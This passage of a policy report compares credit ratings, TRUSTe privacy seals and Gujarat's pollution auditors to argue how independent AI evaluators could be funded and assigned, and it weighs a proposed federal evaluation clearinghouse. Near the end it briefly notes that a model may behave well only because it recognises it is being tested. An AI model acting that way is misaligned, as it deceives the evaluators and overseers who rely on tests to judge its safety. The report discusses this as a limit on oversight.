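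The threat of more liability under the Dodd-Frank Act does not seem to have made credit ratings more accurate. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found that rating agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and more false warnings after the act, and that investors learned less from a downgrade. The researchers think the agencies were protecting their reputations. AI evaluators who fear blame might similarly call every model risky, which would do little to help a hospital choose between two models.

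### Websites with privacy seals

In the late 1990s, American officials were deciding whether to regulate privacy on the web. TRUSTe, a private organisation founded in 1997, offered a seal to websites that met its privacy standards. The Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation, and in 2001 it approved TRUSTe to run a compliance programme under the federal children's privacy law.

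Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seals marked trustworthy sites. For about half a million of the most popular sites, he compared lists of seal holders with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose board he advised. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs sites offered and scanned for spyware, and it looked for scams and other dangers.

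| Sites | Number checked | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A well-informed visitor should therefore have been slightly more suspicious of a site with the seal, although about 95% of those sites were trustworthy.

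Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the worst candidates have the most to gain from a credential and so apply for it most eagerly. A site that sends its users junk mail needs a seal more than a famous shop does. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones.

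TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own answers to its questions, although a strict certifier could have rejected the bad applicants. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and a test address given to it received 485 emails a week.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one first had to change its policies, practices or website. The reply is partly fair, because the seal concerned privacy, while SiteAdvisor also tested for other things. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's data are therefore weaker evidence about whether TRUSTe enforced its own standard than about whether visitors could rely on the seal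 as a general sign of good conduct, which is how he thinks they understood it.

The result is also weaker outside the popular sites. On TRUSTe's full list of 1,554 sites in January 2006, 3.4% were untrustworthy. But when Edelman limited the comparison to sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail the tests in more ways, TRUSTe's sites still did significantly worse.

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, evaluated applicants in more detail and got a better result, although three bad sites are too few to prove much. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the scheme to new applicants. A careful AI evaluator could lose business in the same way if buyers can't tell its seal from a cheaper one.

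### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified site annually, but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It became a for-profit company in 2008, yet kept recertifying sites that described it as a non-profit, using wording TRUSTe had given them.

The company settled, agreeing to pay $200,000 and stop misrepresenting its certification process (FTC, 2015). It kept its role in the children's privacy programme, but had to maintain detailed records for ten years and give the FTC more information each year. TRUSTe also certified companies under an official agreement on moving personal data between Europe and the United States (EPIC, *FTC Fines TRUSTe, Privacy Certification Company*, 2014), so its seal mattered to regulators as well as shoppers.

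The FTC only had to show that TRUSTe had broken its promises, not that any site had mistreated its visitors. The same approach would work against an AI evaluator that promised to retest a chatbot after every major update and didn't, but not against one that promised very little and did it. The FTC also acted late, eight years after the first missed checks.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make private assessors honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator.

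The written rules were strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

The audit reports were widely distrusted. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, much less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably inventing the numbers.

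With the regulator's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They randomly put about half of the plants under a new system:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees ($900) |
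| Repeat checks | Little oversight | A second team measured a random 20% of readings again, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the researchers sent second teams to these plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit. The auditors had reported most of their readings as just below the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention.

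The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants vary). The pollution figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to about 0.11 if the most extreme readings are capped. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, whose reports the regulator was most likely to act on. It used its harshest penalties more than 70% of the time on plants at over ten times the limit, but rarely on plants slightly over it.

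In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. Their certificates and staff were the same under both systems, so the difference can't be due to better auditors or better training.

This is strong evidence that a credential does not make an assessor honest when the client can punish honesty. It does not show that credentials are useless, because every auditor in the experiment had one and the researchers could not compare certified auditors with uncertified ones. Auditors also need the skill to measure smoke, however honest they are.

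The researchers also could not tell which part of the new system mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the parts probably depend on each other. A plant could still bribe an auditor who got a higher fee but faced no repeat checks, and repeat checks would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work.

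Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the second teams began to collude with the auditors.

### The Federation's clearinghouse for AI evaluators

In September 2026 Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia proposed a similar arrangement for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) asks for a federal clearinghouse that would:

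- oversee AI auditing firms, under direct government supervision
- accredit auditors against minimum standards
- fund their work through fees from developers that opt in
- assign an auditor to each audit, so that the developer doesn't choose.

Money from a common pool would help evaluators who can't risk offending a client. Tech Policy Press, which in 2025 published a plan to fund independent assessors, notes that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

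The proposal adds central payment and assignment to the kind of accreditation Gujarat already had. This makes it more promising than accreditation alone or the EU's system, in which developers usually choose and pay their notified bodies.

The clearinghouse's weakest feature is that joining would be voluntary for developers. Plants in Gujarat could lose their water and electricity for failing to file an audit, yet about 30% filed nothing in a typical year, some because they disputed that the rule covered them. An AI developer that disliked its assigned auditor could leave the scheme and stop paying fees. If two or three companies supplied most of the money, the clearinghouse might become as anxious to please them as a single evaluator is now. Congress could prevent this by making the fees compulsory for the largest developers.

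Garcia and Siegel Singh want government supervision partly because they expect federal agencies to become less independent after recent Supreme Court rulings. They see private auditors as a way to keep some neutral expertise. But the clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure, as CAISI apparently did. Fixed terms for its directors and a duty to publish its assignments would each protect it only partly.

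They also cite company accounts, which auditors check under the supervision of an independent board. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so this model leaves the main conflict of interest in place. Three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left this requirement out of the 2002 law that created the board. The board's inspection results have also become hard to interpret. Its August 2026 reports showed such large improvements at the four biggest firms that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) questioned whether the results were believable.

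In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a neutral board would choose the rating agency for each complex security. The SEC reported in 2012, held a public discussion in 2013 and left issuers free to choose their own rating agencies.

### Where AI differs from bonds and smoke

People discovered the failures of ratings, seals and pollution audits because they could eventually check the assessors' claims. This is only partly true of AI:

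| Claim | How someone could check it later |
|---|---|
| This bond is very safe | See whether the borrower pays |
| This site respects its visitors | Sign up and count the junk mail |
| This plant's smoke is within the limit | Measure the smoke again |
| This chatbot refuses requests for help with self-harm | Repeat the tests on the same version |
| This model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Wait, possibly for decades |

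Repeat checks could work better for the chatbot than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the tested version, while a factory's smoke varies from week to week. A clearinghouse could have a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of the tests and pay bonuses for results that are confirmed. But a flat fee that covered only a small computing budget would reward evaluators for missing dangerous abilities, since AISI found that hacking scores rise steeply with the budget. Low prices in Gujarat similarly rewarded auditors for not measuring.

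Random assignment would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, where any certified auditor could measure the same few pollutants. AI evaluators specialise, and perhaps only two or three organisations could properly test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, which would suit AI.

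Repeat tests only confirm that an evaluator did the work properly, not that the test predicts anything about real use. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, a second evaluator will probably get the same misleading result.

Track records would not help much with catastrophes either. Suppose a lenient evaluator approves models that each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a strict evaluator approves models with a 0.1% chance. If each approves ten models that stay in use for five years, the lenient evaluator has about a 60% chance of a perfect record, compared with 95% for the strict one. By contrast, a few dozen measurements in Gujarat were enough to expose auditors who had hidden more than half of the violations.

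Gujarat's auditors could also compare their readings with a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of smoke. No numerical limit exists for catastrophic risk from AI, so even honest, well-paid evaluators could disagree about whether a model was safe enough to release.
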